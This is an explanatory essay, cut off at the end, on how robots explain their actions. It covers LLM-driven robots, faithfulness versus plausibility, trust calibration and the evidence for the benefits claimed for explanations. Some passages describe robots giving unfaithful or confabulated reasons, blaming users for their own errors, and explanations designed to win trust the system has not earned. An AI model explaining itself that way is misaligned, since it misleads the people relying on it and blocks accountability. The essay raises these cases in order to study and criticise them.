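# Explanations in human-robot interaction: accountability, trust, efficiency and the opacity of language models

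## What a robot's explanation is and what language models do in robots

Explainable robotics, a branch of human-robot interaction research, studies how robots can explain to the people around them what they did and why, what they will do next, and what went wrong. Programs that explain themselves date back at least to the 1970s, when MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A robot that runs on hand-written rules can do much the same. In the 2020s roboticists began to build large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, into their robots, and these models contain no such list of rules.

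In *GRACE* (2024), Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues describe a household robot that can predict, from common sense, that it should not vacuum during a social gathering, though it may still be unsure whether to vacuum before the guests come or after they leave. Suppose the robot's owner has friends round and, out of habit, tells it to vacuum the living room. The robot stays on its charging station, and one of the friends asks why. A robot like this is called a social robot because it works among people, in a home, hospital, school or shop, and they expect it to follow their norms.

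### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, here, is an answer to why a robot did, will do or failed to do something, which the robot can give in words, pictures or movement. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and found that they ask why one thing happened instead of another and rarely expect the complete cause. The complete cause of the robot staying put would include its camera, its battery, the wording of the command and its engineering. For the guest on the sofa, "You are talking, and the vacuum is loud" is enough. The owner may want to know why the robot set aside an instruction, since what counts as a good answer depends on what the listener already believes. Probabilities make poor explanations on their own. A guest who hears that vacuuming has a 90% chance of being unwelcome still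 doesn't know why it would be unwelcome.

A robot has to explain refusals, choices, plans and failures differently. If it refuses to clean the living room, it has to give its reasons for not doing as it was told. If it chooses between two acceptable tasks, such as cleaning the kitchen or the living room, it has to say why it chose that one. If it plans to clean the kitchen now and the living room once the guests have gone, it has to account for the steps and their order. If it fails because of a jammed brush, a useful explanation names the fault and perhaps what a person could do about it. An observer can easily confuse these cases, because a robot may sit still whether it is refusing, waiting or broken down.

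The timing and channel of an explanation matter too. The robot could announce beforehand that it will clean the living room later, comment while passing the door, or answer the next morning when the owner finds crumbs. It could speak, show a map on the owner's phone with the living room greyed out, or turn towards the guests and then back to its charger. *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (Doğan, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) recommends fitting the channel to the person. A child may not understand complex sentences, someone who cannot see a map cannot use it, and a gesture that is clear in one culture may be ambiguous in another.

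People want to ask robots about more than why they did something. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions from them. The largest group, 21.4%, asked for details of what the robot had done, such as which objects it used, what temperature it chose and where it put things. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and 28% of those named an alternative that the robot had passed over. When participants rated how important it was to get an answer, questions about how the robot would handle possible problems and make sure it did the job correctly ranked highest, and why-questions ranked second lowest. These results challenge the field's focus on why-questions, though the participants were watching short clips of somebody else's robot, and most of the clips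 showed things going well.

Surprise changes the picture. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people from universities written scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before it had collected any cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by about 3.3. The participants then rated six sorts of explanation for usefulness, also out of five. Those that named the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. Longer accounts of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and statements of the action alone or the general goal alone got 1.53 and 1.59. In the living room, then, "I am keeping the house clean" is close to worthless and "your guests are talking" is about right. (The sample was small, and these are preferences on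 paper; nobody in the study had to work with a robot.)

### Transparency, trust and the other terms

Transparency means disclosing what a robot can and cannot do. Telling the owner in a leaflet that the robot recognises people only in good light makes the robot more transparent, but it does not explain what the robot did on a particular evening.

Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues are among the many researchers who call for explanations on the grounds of accountability, trust and efficiency. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what a robot did and can face consequences. If a guest trips over a vacuuming robot and breaks a wrist, those who might be accountable include the owner, the manufacturer and the company that supplied the language model, but not the robot, even if it can talk fluently.

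Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot. After a few sensible refusals, the owner may stop checking and let the robot choose its own cleaning times. Calibrated trust means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong, while overtrust means relying on it more than its reliability warrants. An explanation that raises trust is therefore not necessarily helpful. If the robot regularly mistakes voices on the television for guests, an owner who has stopped checking overtrusts it, and the floors stay dirty.

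Interaction efficiency is how quickly a person and a robot finish a shared task, and with how few errors and how little effort. If a robot explains that it is waiting for the guests to leave, its owner doesn't need to repeat the command or get up to check the battery. Any measure of efficiency should also count the time spent listening to the explanation.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations applies to all of these. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines an explanation as plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the model it explains. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) measures faithfulness through the difference between the set of factors that the explanation implies were influential and the set that truly were.

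Suppose the robot tells the guest that it is staying put because people are talking, but its battery is nearly flat and it would have stayed put in an empty room. People are talking and the vacuum is loud, but the explanation is still unfaithful because it names a factor that made no difference and omits the one that did. The guest can't tell, but someone who could rerun the evening without the guests would find out. Matton's method similarly changes one factor in the model's input and checks whether the output changes. Even so, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model.

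### Four jobs for a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a very large collection of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers set the numbers by training the network on an enormous amount of writing. Many current models also take in images, and many produce reasoning text, which is working written out before the answer. Researchers call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read the steps in between as reasons.

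The most familiar use of an LLM in a robot is conversation. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes list robots that use these models to coach people in wellbeing, keep older adults company, guide museum visitors and help shoppers. In these robots the model produces speech, and something else may well control the robot's movement.

A second job is to judge what is socially appropriate, and GRACE shows how this works in practice. Software turns the scene into a written description from a list of features: how many people there are, which way they face, whether music is playing. It then asks the LLM, separately for each action, how appropriate that action would be on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Doğan and colleagues do not simply take the model's first answer. They take the probability *p* that the model assigns to each of the five scores and compute the weighted sum

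score = 1·*p*₁ + 2·*p*₂ + 3·*p*₃ + 4·*p*₄ + 5·*p*₅.

If the model gave vacuuming a probability of 0.7 for a score of 1, 0.2 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 3 (invented figures), the result would be 1.4, which means the robot should leave the vacuum off but doesn't explain why. GRACE relies on the LLM's score alone only in scenes where people are likely to agree. Elsewhere it adjusts the score using reasons that people have supplied, such as a child standing next to the robot.

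LLMs can also plan a robot's tasks. When the owner says "get the house ready for tonight", the model breaks the request into steps, such as picking up the toys, vacuuming and returning to the charger. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) gives SayCan as an early example. In SayCan, an LLM suggests suitable actions and the system selects from skills the robot has already learned, which keeps the plan within what the robot can physically do. In other systems in the survey, the LLM writes code for the robot instead of a list of steps.

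The last job is to choose the robot's actions. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. Engineers commonly train robot models from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes someone remotely operating the robot through the same task hundreds of times, after which a model trained on the recordings can do it. Such a model can steer the vacuum away from the sofa without using or producing any sentence about guests.

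### How far language models now drive robots

General-purpose LLMs have started to control robots' limbs, a job that until recently could fairly be assumed to belong to specialised software while the LLM handled conversation and planning. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in November 2026, tested LLMs on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks, then attempted each task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Success varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, and Astra succeeded in every toy piano and abacus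 episode. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Physical robots are harder to control, but the models are improving fast at this too. The robotics company XDOF had LLMs control two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, ranks LLMs first and second on its index, ahead of every model built for robot control.

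How well an LLM controls a robot depends largely on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found in its own tests that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Delay is another reason to divide the work, since an LLM can take a long time between commands, as *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out. This division affects explanations because the LLM may have decided that the robot should go round the sofa, while the reason the robot clipped the coffee table lies in a controller that the LLM only supervises.

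### Deciding and wording

Imagine two robots that give the guest the same answer: "I am waiting because you have company." The first follows a programmer's rule that blocks vacuuming whenever the camera counts more than two people in a room. Its event log, a time-stamped record of what it sensed, decided and did, shows that at 19:42 it counted five people, applied the rule and postponed the task. An LLM turns that entry into a polite sentence. The sentence may leave something out or get a detail wrong, but anyone with the log can check it. Wachowiak and colleagues describe such a system, by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, which stores a robot's logs in a database. When a person asks a question, an LLM looks up the relevant entries and summarises them.

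In the other robot, the LLM made the decision. The log contains only the description of the scene and a score of 1.4 for vacuuming. When the guest asks why, the model writes new text. It may name the factor that lowered the score, or it may name the factor that people usually give for not vacuuming at a party. These could easily be the same factor, in which case the answer is faithful, but it is impossible to tell from the answer or the log whether they are.

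The first design can go wrong in a similar way if the engineers don't give the LLM access to the robot's log. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that an LLM without these records may confabulate, producing plausible answers unrelated to what the robot did. Many robots will also combine the two designs, using one model to choose movements and another to talk. The second model then receives only the information about the movements that the engineers have arranged to pass to it.

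## The case for robots that explain themselves, and the doubts about it

Doğan and colleagues make the usual case for explanations in one sentence of the GRACE paper. They write that explanations are "essential to ensure accountability", trust and efficient interaction between people and robots, and that the black-box nature of LLMs makes this a hard area to work in. The sentence doesn't specify who explains what to whom, and in GRACE people and the robot explain things to each other. A person who gives the robot reasons improves its judgement but learns nothing about how it judges. Most of the argument over accountability, trust and efficiency is about the robot's explanations to people.

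### How explanations should help

Suppose a guest trips over a vacuuming robot and breaks a wrist. If the robot can only report that it was cleaning, the guest has nothing to dispute. If it reports that it counted nobody in the room, the guest can object that five people were there, an engineer can look for the fault in the camera or in the software that describes the scene, and the guest's lawyer knows which company to contact. If it reports that it counted five people but started anyway because its owner had told it to, the dispute is about the owner's command and whoever decided that a command should outrank the safety of guests.

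Either way, outsiders can check the stated reason and object to it, and a person or company has to answer the objection. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes propose something similar when they ask for decisions that users can read and contest. They warn that without this, a robot that adapts to people risks repeating its mistakes about them. The argument depends on the reported reason being the real one, because otherwise the engineer will look in the wrong place.

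The argument about trust is that explanations help people predict what a robot will do, and so judge when to rely on it. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues write in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that explanations can show people how a robot works, whether it decides for the right reasons and what it will do next. An owner who has heard "I don't vacuum while people are talking" can predict that the robot will start once the guests have left, and may suspect that a talk show on the radio would stop it too. If both predictions come true, the owner knows when the robot can be relied on to vacuum and when the radio has to be turned off first.

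The same survey points out that explanations should sometimes lower trust. If the robot correctly stays on its charger but explains that it counted nine people, when the room contains five people and a pile of coats, its owner learns to be wary of its next decision.

Because the argument is about prediction, researchers can test it without asking people how they feel about the robot. They can describe a new situation and ask what the robot will do, or describe a decision and ask what change would have led the robot to decide differently. Love, Andriella and Alenyà ran a test of the first kind outside the laboratory, using explanations that the robot generated and selected automatically. They complain that most research on explainable robots presents explanations in controlled settings, and that researchers often pick the explanations by hand.

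Explanations can save time by helping people fix a robot's problem. Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, showed 372 people online a video of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a requested cup. The cup was slightly out of the robot's reach, which the viewers didn't know. Someone in the room who knew this could push the cup closer in a second, but otherwise they might repeat the command, restart the robot, inspect the gripper, or fetch the cup and stop asking the robot for things. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, want explanations to let people diagnose and help with problems that may otherwise stop a robot from finishing its task. The robot could explain reactively, after a failure, or proactively, before the failure, when an assumption behind its plan turns out to be false.

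The survey by Wachowiak and colleagues also argues that, in teams generally, a person who understands the robot can anticipate it and adapt. But it lists ways explanations could make a team worse. Listening takes mental effort, a badly timed explanation distracts, and engineers may settle for a less capable model because it is easier to explain. If someone has to read the robot's reasons before approving each step, the job takes longer but the person may catch more errors, which a researcher who measured only time would miss.

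### The works behind the claim

Doğan and colleagues compared GRACE's scores with people's scores and left testing it on a robot for later. They didn't test whether it makes anyone more accountable, more trusting or faster. They cite six earlier works for their claim about these three benefits, only two of which are experiments on how people respond to a robot's explanations.

For accountability, they cite only Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020), a survey of the concepts and open problems of explainable AI. Such a survey is good evidence that researchers expect explanations to support accountability, but it can't show that anyone has had to answer for a robot's mistake because the robot explained it.

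They cite two works on trust. Siau and Wang (2018) wrote an essay, published in a business technology journal, on building trust in AI and robots. Edmonds and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment, published in *Science Robotics*, on whether people trust a robot more when it explains its behaviour.

The remaining three works are cited for the claim about efficiency. Sridharan and Meadows (2019) propose a theory of explanations for human-robot collaboration, and Setchi and colleagues (2020) give an overview of explainable robotics. Das and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of a robot's failures help people fix them. Both experiments predate robots that use an LLM to make decisions, so neither could test whether explanations still work when even the engineers can't read the robot's reasons.

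Some of the same researchers have since repeated the claim with small changes. Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, cite the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues again, but this time to support the claim about trust. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes give one reference for accountability, two for trust and five for efficiency, so accountability still has the least support. Their wording is more careful than GRACE's: they write that explainability is "closely tied to increased perceived trust". Perceived trust is what a questionnaire measures, and it can rise whether or not the robot deserves it.

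### What people want to know, and when

People want explanations from robots, at least when something has gone wrong. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, showed 186 people 16 videos of seven types of situation, from smooth successes to errors and tasks the robot couldn't do. After each video, participants indicated whether and how they wanted the robot to communicate. Explaining why ranked first or second in every type of situation except the one where the robot simply did its job. Apologising, asking for help and the other options suited far fewer situations. Situations that called for an explanation included a robot breaking a social norm and a robot unsure how to fulfil a request, according to STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), a news item from the training centre where Wachowiak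 was a doctoral student.

In the cup experiment, Han and Yanco also found that viewers thought the robot should explain itself. This held for all six versions of the video, which differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. The viewers' questions depended on what they had seen. They asked why the robot had failed and why it kept moving its arm, and when it had done nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour.

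A robot has two reasons to refuse a command that is both rude and impossible, such as to vacuum during a party on an empty battery. Zhu and Williams varied how badly a command broke a norm and how far it exceeded the robot's abilities, and measured which responses people preferred. They suggest that a robot should consistently include the normative reason when it rejects a command. This can conflict with the goal of faithful explanation. A robot that checks its battery first may refuse without considering the guests, and mentioning them would then give the owner a reason that played no part in the refusal.

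The questions that people ask also depend on how they learned about the robot's work. In the dataset of household questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected, 36% of the questions about written reports asked for details of the task, against 16% of those about videos, in which the participants had seen many of the details for themselves. Beginners spent 23.3% of their questions on such details and people with more experience of robots spent 15.7%. The experienced group asked more about how the robot would handle difficulties and how it reached decisions. (It had only 24 members, so these differences are rough.)

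The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes why-questions as probably the most difficult and most important kind. Their low rank in the dataset study is only mild evidence against this, since they averaged 3.58 on a five-point scale, against 4.01 for the top category, and no category fell below 3.5. These ratings are hard to use as evidence that explanations help people, because the participants didn't have to stop what they were doing to hear one, or listen to the same robot every evening for a month. Most people will accept an explanation that doesn't inconvenience them, so roboticists can learn from these studies when to offer one, but not whether it does the listener any good.

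### Explanations that impress people for the wrong reasons

The most troubling doubt is that explanations may influence people even when they contain nothing useful. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary language, another used ordinary language without giving reasons, and the third displayed only numbers called Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each available action is. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action.

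Participants with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking. They rated this robot the hardest of the three to understand, yet considered it more intelligent, and many expected to be able to use the numbers to diagnose or predict its behaviour. Participants without that background also thought it was intelligent, reasoning that a robot whose language was so incomprehensible had to be clever. Neither group could have done much with the numbers, because a Q-value gives the robot's estimate of an action's value but not the reasons for it, so it wouldn't help anyone find the cause of a failure.

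Ehsan and Riedl call this a pitfall, an unintended harm from an explanation. They hadn't expected the numbers they showed to raise anyone's opinion of the robot. A dark pattern deliberately tricks people into acting against their own interests, and a company could turn a pitfall into one by using it on purpose. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes how this could work. Merely adding explanations can make people trust an automated decision more and consider it fairer. A company that also had psychological data on its customers could design explanations to win trust that the system hasn't earned.

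Even an explanation that has the form of a reason but no content, such as "I am not vacuuming because it is not time to vacuum," can make people more willing to go along with a robot. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation. According to Ehsan and Riedl, this pitfall arises partly because people tend to accept an explanation without much thought unless something makes them think.

Robots may have an extra advantage in getting people to believe their explanations. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* lists two beliefs that people hold about robots, that "robots do not lie" and that what a robot knows is correct. Yet people generally start out with little trust in robots, according to a literature review discussed in the survey by Wachowiak and colleagues. Both could be true, since someone may doubt that a robot can carry a tray but believe whatever it reports about the tray. If so, people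 are less wary of a robot's explanations than of its physical abilities.

Doğan, Markelius and Gunes favour explanations but share the worry. They write that LLMs can generate fluent and persuasive explanations but often fall back on generic, superficial ones. When a robot justifies afterwards how it has adapted to someone, they describe its explanations as "performative rationalisations" more than genuine means of accountability.

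Defenders reply that these are arguments against bad explanations, and that silence is also dangerous. When a robot sits still and gives no reason, the people around it supply their own, such as a fault or a flat battery, and act on that. Ehsan and Riedl don't recommend silence either. They want designers to test explanations on different kinds of people, since pitfalls only appear when people react in ways the designers didn't expect. They also recommend explanations that reveal the system's weak points and explanations that make the listener think, for example by asking what the robot would have done if one thing had been different. The vacuuming robot might say that it has counted nine people and that it often mistakes coats for people. An owner who hears this will probably check whether some of the nine are coats on the sofa.

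This reply is reasonable, but the "useful cognitive friction" that Ehsan and Riedl want explanations to add takes time. The more a designer does to protect people from overtrust, the less an explanation can improve efficiency, so the grounds that Doğan and colleagues list together may conflict.

Defenders can also point to experiments in which explanations improved people's opinion of a robot after it had failed. Yadollahi and colleagues collected 415 usable responses in an online study of two robots: Furhat, a stationary robot with an expressive projected face, and Pepper, a humanoid on a mobile base with a fixed face. Participants first watched their robot do well or badly in a restaurant, then watched it make three mistakes in a museum, such as speaking over a visitor. In half of the museum videos, the robot explained each mistake in one sentence. Furhat's explanations raised ratings of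 how well it perceived and interpreted what was going on, whether people expected little or a lot of it. Pepper's explanations made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that Pepper's mistakes, which included dropping an object, were too disruptive for a one-sentence explanation to make up for.

Even the Furhat result is fragile. The comparisons between pairs of groups gave p-values of 0.04 and 0.03, but the test across all four groups found no significant difference in the same rating (p = 0.23). The study had no questionnaire specifically about trust. Every explanation also began with "Sorry", while the robot in the other videos ignored its mistakes, so the apology may explain part of the result. A little evidence from robot navigation points the other way. In *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors* (2024), people rated apologetic explanations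 poorly on every measure and generally rated explanations that named a constraint highly. Three of the six explanations in the museum videos also blamed the visitor for the robot's mistake, saying that the visitor was standing too far away or speaking too quietly. If people like a robot better after it blames them, that is not clearly evidence in favour of explanations.

### When an explanation is a burden

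Doubters also argue that explanations are often tiresome, and that a robot that explains everything will annoy people and distract them from other things. In the museum videos, three one-sentence explanations lengthened Furhat's video from 100 seconds to 130 and Pepper's from 120 to 138. The extra six to ten seconds per mistake is worthwhile if it saves the visitor a minute of confusion, but a nuisance if the visitor had already worked out what was wrong.

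Explanations can also upset people. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes imagine a robot that keeps its distance from a neurodivergent person and explains, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." The person wasn't uncomfortable, but the robot's model, trained mostly on data from neurotypical people, misread the person's gaze or tone of voice. The robot then presents its mistake to the person as a kindness. Long explanations may also work less well for people who are already distressed or have a lot on their minds, which is common in care homes and clinics.

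According to the same three authors, Guerdan, Raymond and colleagues found that explanations improved both performance and people's experience in complex interactions, but added little when a task was simple or transparent. If a robot is carrying a plate to the sink, for example, anyone can see why without being told.

The two sides hardly disagree about simple tasks. The 186 people who watched Wachowiak and Fenn's videos didn't rank explanations near the top when the robot was behaving normally either. Defenders conclude that a robot should explain selectively. Wang and colleagues have written one algorithm that picks out the actions likely to surprise someone, and another that builds a short explanation from the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. Both run in an existing programming framework for agents, but the researchers haven't yet tried them on a physical robot.

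It is hard for a robot to choose when to explain itself. If it waits to be asked, a person concentrating on their own half of the job may not ask even when an explanation would prevent a mistake, and some people with disabilities may be unable to ask. So the robot has to infer what the people nearby expect and whether they have noticed that something seems wrong. If it misjudges this, it will interrupt people who already understand or stay silent when people are confused.

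The misread visitor is a harder case because the explanation both hurts the person and exposes the robot's mistake. If the robot had silently kept its distance, it would have misread the visitor just as badly, and the visitor could not have corrected it. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes argue for explanations that fit the individual, and for involving the people concerned in designing them. They accept that explanation design alone won't remove a model's biases.

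### Track records, tests and readable movement

Most people rely on lifts without wanting explanations from them, because they have used lifts before and assume that an inspector has tested this one. A doubter can ask why a robot should be different. An owner who has watched a robot wait until the end of twenty dinner parties has better reason to trust it at the next one than an owner who has heard it describe its values well. Experience does seem to build trust. In the literature review that Wachowiak and colleagues discuss, people's trust in robots tended to start low and rise with use.

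Test results can also answer some of the questions that people care about most. The dataset's questions about potential problems include "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", which someone could answer by making the robot drop a shirt. Anyone thinking of buying a robot to load the dishwasher would learn more from the poor dishwasher results in the Artificial Analysis tests than from anything the robot could tell them about how it loads dishes.

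The defenders' answer to the track record is that somebody has to live through it. *A matter of consequences* (2024) reports that a robot's errors do more damage to trust when they come at the beginning and when the consequences are severe. At the beginning there isn't yet a record to set against the error, and this is where an explanation might keep people from giving up on a robot that is in fact reliable. (The findings in *A matter of consequences* come from 154 people who worked through an interactive storyboard and six who met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks, so they are a better guide to what people expect to feel than to what happens at home.)

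A track record also covers only the situations that have come up. A robot's record at twenty dinner parties is little guide to how it will act at a wake, or in a living room with coats on the sofa. And the record may be out of date, because the manufacturer can replace the robot's model in an update. *Monetizing Explainable AI* warns that unscrupulous companies can exploit people's assumption that the model stays the same. The warning applies equally to explanations, because an owner who has learned how the old model decides may be wrong about the new one.

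The doubters seem to have the stronger argument when the decision is whether to rely on a robot at all, because tests measure what the robot does and an explanation is at best a clue to it. Explanations look most useful for deciding what to test. Once the robot has mentioned nine people, the owner knows to put some coats on the sofa and see what happens. Tests are less useful to the guest with the broken wrist. A manufacturer can truthfully reply that the robot avoids people 99% of the time, but the guest still won't know what went wrong that evening or whose fault it was.

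Readable movement is the third alternative. A robot can look at the cup, reach for it, point at an obstacle or flash a light, and nobody has to stop and listen. But people can misread these signals. In the cup experiment, the robot couldn't reach the cup and shook its head without moving its arm. Viewers took this as a refusal and wanted to know why it had disobeyed. Someone who thinks this might argue with the robot or complain to the manufacturer, when the robot only needed someone to move the cup. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* (Ngo, 2024) compared ways of communicating failures with people and the robot in the same room, and participants preferred speech to non-verbal explanations. Movement seems to be a good way to show what a robot is about to do, but a poor way to show why it stopped.

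### Where the two sides part

Hardly anyone on either side wants a robot that explains everything, and nobody defends false explanations. The remaining dispute is mostly factual and concerns four questions.

- Are the accounts true? The arguments from accountability and from calibrated trust both need the stated reason to be the one that moved the robot. Doubters suspect that an LLM can offer only a plausible one.
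- Do they make people's trust fit the robot's reliability? If the defenders are right, a good robot's explanations should raise trust and a bad robot's should lower it. The numbers in the lava field suggest that trust may go up in both cases.
- Do they save time? The answer depends on whether the wrong guesses that an explanation prevents would have taken longer than listening to it, and probably on how hard the task is.
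- Do they help to hold anyone responsible? GRACE offers one survey in support of this. Better evidence would be a case in which an injured person, an owner or a regulator got an answer out of a company that they wouldn't have got without the robot's explanation.

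## The argument that a language model cannot report its own reasons

The doubters' case against LLMs rests on how these models produce text. It has four steps.

1. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision.
2. When an LLM decides, those factors act inside a computation over billions of learned numbers, which leaves no record in words.
3. When someone asks the LLM why, it carries out further computation, and the result is text that is likely to follow the question.
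4. Nothing in the way engineers build or train the model guarantees that this text describes the computation behind the decision.

The steps of this argument support only the claim that an LLM's answer about its reasons may be true or false, and that a listener can't tell which from the answer alone. They don't establish that an LLM cannot report its own reasons, though people sometimes conclude this.

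### The record that a planner leaves

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for actions that reach a stated goal without breaking any stated rule. Suppose we add one to the robot whose log recorded five people at 19:42 and a rule against vacuuming around more than two. The goal is a clean living-room floor by noon tomorrow, and quiet hours run from ten at night to eight in the morning. The planner evaluates three starting times.

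| Starting time | Outcome | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 19:42 tonight | rejected | five people in the room, limit two |
| 23:00 tonight | rejected | quiet hours |
| 9:00 tomorrow | chosen | breaks no rule, meets the deadline |

The robot can use this table to answer both the guest and the owner who asks why it won't start at eleven, when everyone has gone home. An engineer can change the count from five to two, run the planner again and see that the robot would have started at once.

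The record includes the limit of two people but not the programmer's reason for choosing two, and if the camera counted coats as people, the record contains the same mistake. A real planner may reject thousands of options, so somebody has to decide which ones to mention. Still, the file contains all the rejected options and the rules against them, in the terms the program used.

Roboticists had good reasons to move on from hand-written rules. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes describe rule-based social robots as rigid, hard to scale and poor at handling new contexts. The table of rules doesn't cover a wake or a sleeping baby, but an LLM's training text has plenty about both.

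### A score without a reason

GRACE's scoring method comes from *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023), which tested whether LLMs could predict how people judge a robot. Zhang and Soh described each household scene in text, down to details such as the 0.92-metre radius of a group of four people, and had the LLM choose a letter from A (very inappropriate) to E (very appropriate).

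Each answer was a single token, the smallest piece of text that an LLM handles, so Zhang and Soh could compare the probabilities of the five answers without favouring short ones. The model's entire output was therefore one letter. Doğan and colleagues likewise restricted the models in GRACE to giving only a rating. With the Llama models, they also blocked nine words that might have started a sentence, including "The" and "Answer".

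Suppose the robot is considering whether to vacuum the hallway while guests talk in the living room, and the LLM gives the scores from 1 to 5 the invented probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The robot's software then computes

1(0.05) + 2(0.10) + 3(0.20) + 4(0.40) + 5(0.25) = 3.70,

which is between neutral and appropriate. If the engineers have set the threshold at 3.5, the robot starts vacuuming. Nobody can tell from the 3.70 whether the guests, the noise or the risk of someone tripping kept the score below 5. The five probabilities don't help either, because they belong to possible answers and not to features of the scene.

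The sum also discards how spread out the probabilities were. If the model had given 0.325 to a score of 1 and 0.675 to a score of 5, the result would again be 3.70, even though the model would now be giving vacuuming about a one in three chance of being very inappropriate. The standard deviation would rise from about 1.1 to 1.9, but a robot that reported only its score would sound equally confident in both cases.

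An engineer could look for the reason by experiment. The scenes in the original dataset have 29 features, so changing each one in turn would take 29 more runs. But noise may matter only when guests are present, so the engineer would also need to test combinations of features, which include 406 pairs as well as larger groups. Any reason found this way would come from testing the model, not from the model's own account.

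### What happens when the guest asks why

When a guest asks why the robot is vacuuming the hallway, the robot's software passes the question to the LLM. The software, not the LLM, took the last two steps of the decision when it computed the 3.70 and compared it with a threshold that the engineers chose. Unless the engineers include both numbers in the prompt, the LLM has to explain the decision without them. It might write that the hallway is empty and the guests are in another room, which is what a person would probably say.

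The argument usually overlooks what is available when the question comes in the same session, with the description of the scene still in the prompt. The computation that writes the explanation then has access to the intermediate results that shaped the score, and may draw on them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the company's research on the insides of models, lists an October 2025 paper that found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. This counts against the claim that an LLM never has any access to its own workings, though detecting an internal state falls far short of listing everything that moved a score. If the engineers start a fresh session without the scene, or give the question to another model, the explanation can't draw on those intermediate results.

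Zhang and Soh gave a language model called T5 people's initial trust in a robot, described what the robot then did, and asked how much those people would trust it afterwards. T5 tended to repeat the initial rating. The researchers suspected that the prompt's layout was to blame, because it looked like a series of worked examples to copy. When they presented the same information differently, T5's average error fell from 0.211 to 0.165. If T5 had been asked why it expected trust to stay the same, a plausible answer would have cited the robot's performance and left out the layout, which was probably the real cause.

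The same researchers also found that fluent reasoning can be wrong. Their two LLMs did badly on vacuuming and mopping, and in 56 of the 89 failures that they examined, the robot was clearly invading somebody's personal space. They asked both models directly whether it was, and both got all 56 wrong. When they had the larger model, DaVinci, reason step by step, it got 15 right. In one failure it wrote that the closest person was 0.53 metres away and that a working area of 2 metres would therefore not intrude on that person's space. (These models date from 2022, and current ones are much better at this kind of reasoning.)

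This explanation may still be faithful, because the text could accurately record a bad inference. In that case, an engineer could learn from it exactly what to fix. But a false account of some other computation would look just the same. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) make the general point that it remains unclear whether a model's output follows from the reasoning it gives.

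### The gaps that a robot adds

Unlike a chatbot that only processes text, a robot also senses its surroundings and moves, so its explanation of a decision can be wrong even if the LLM reports its own part perfectly.

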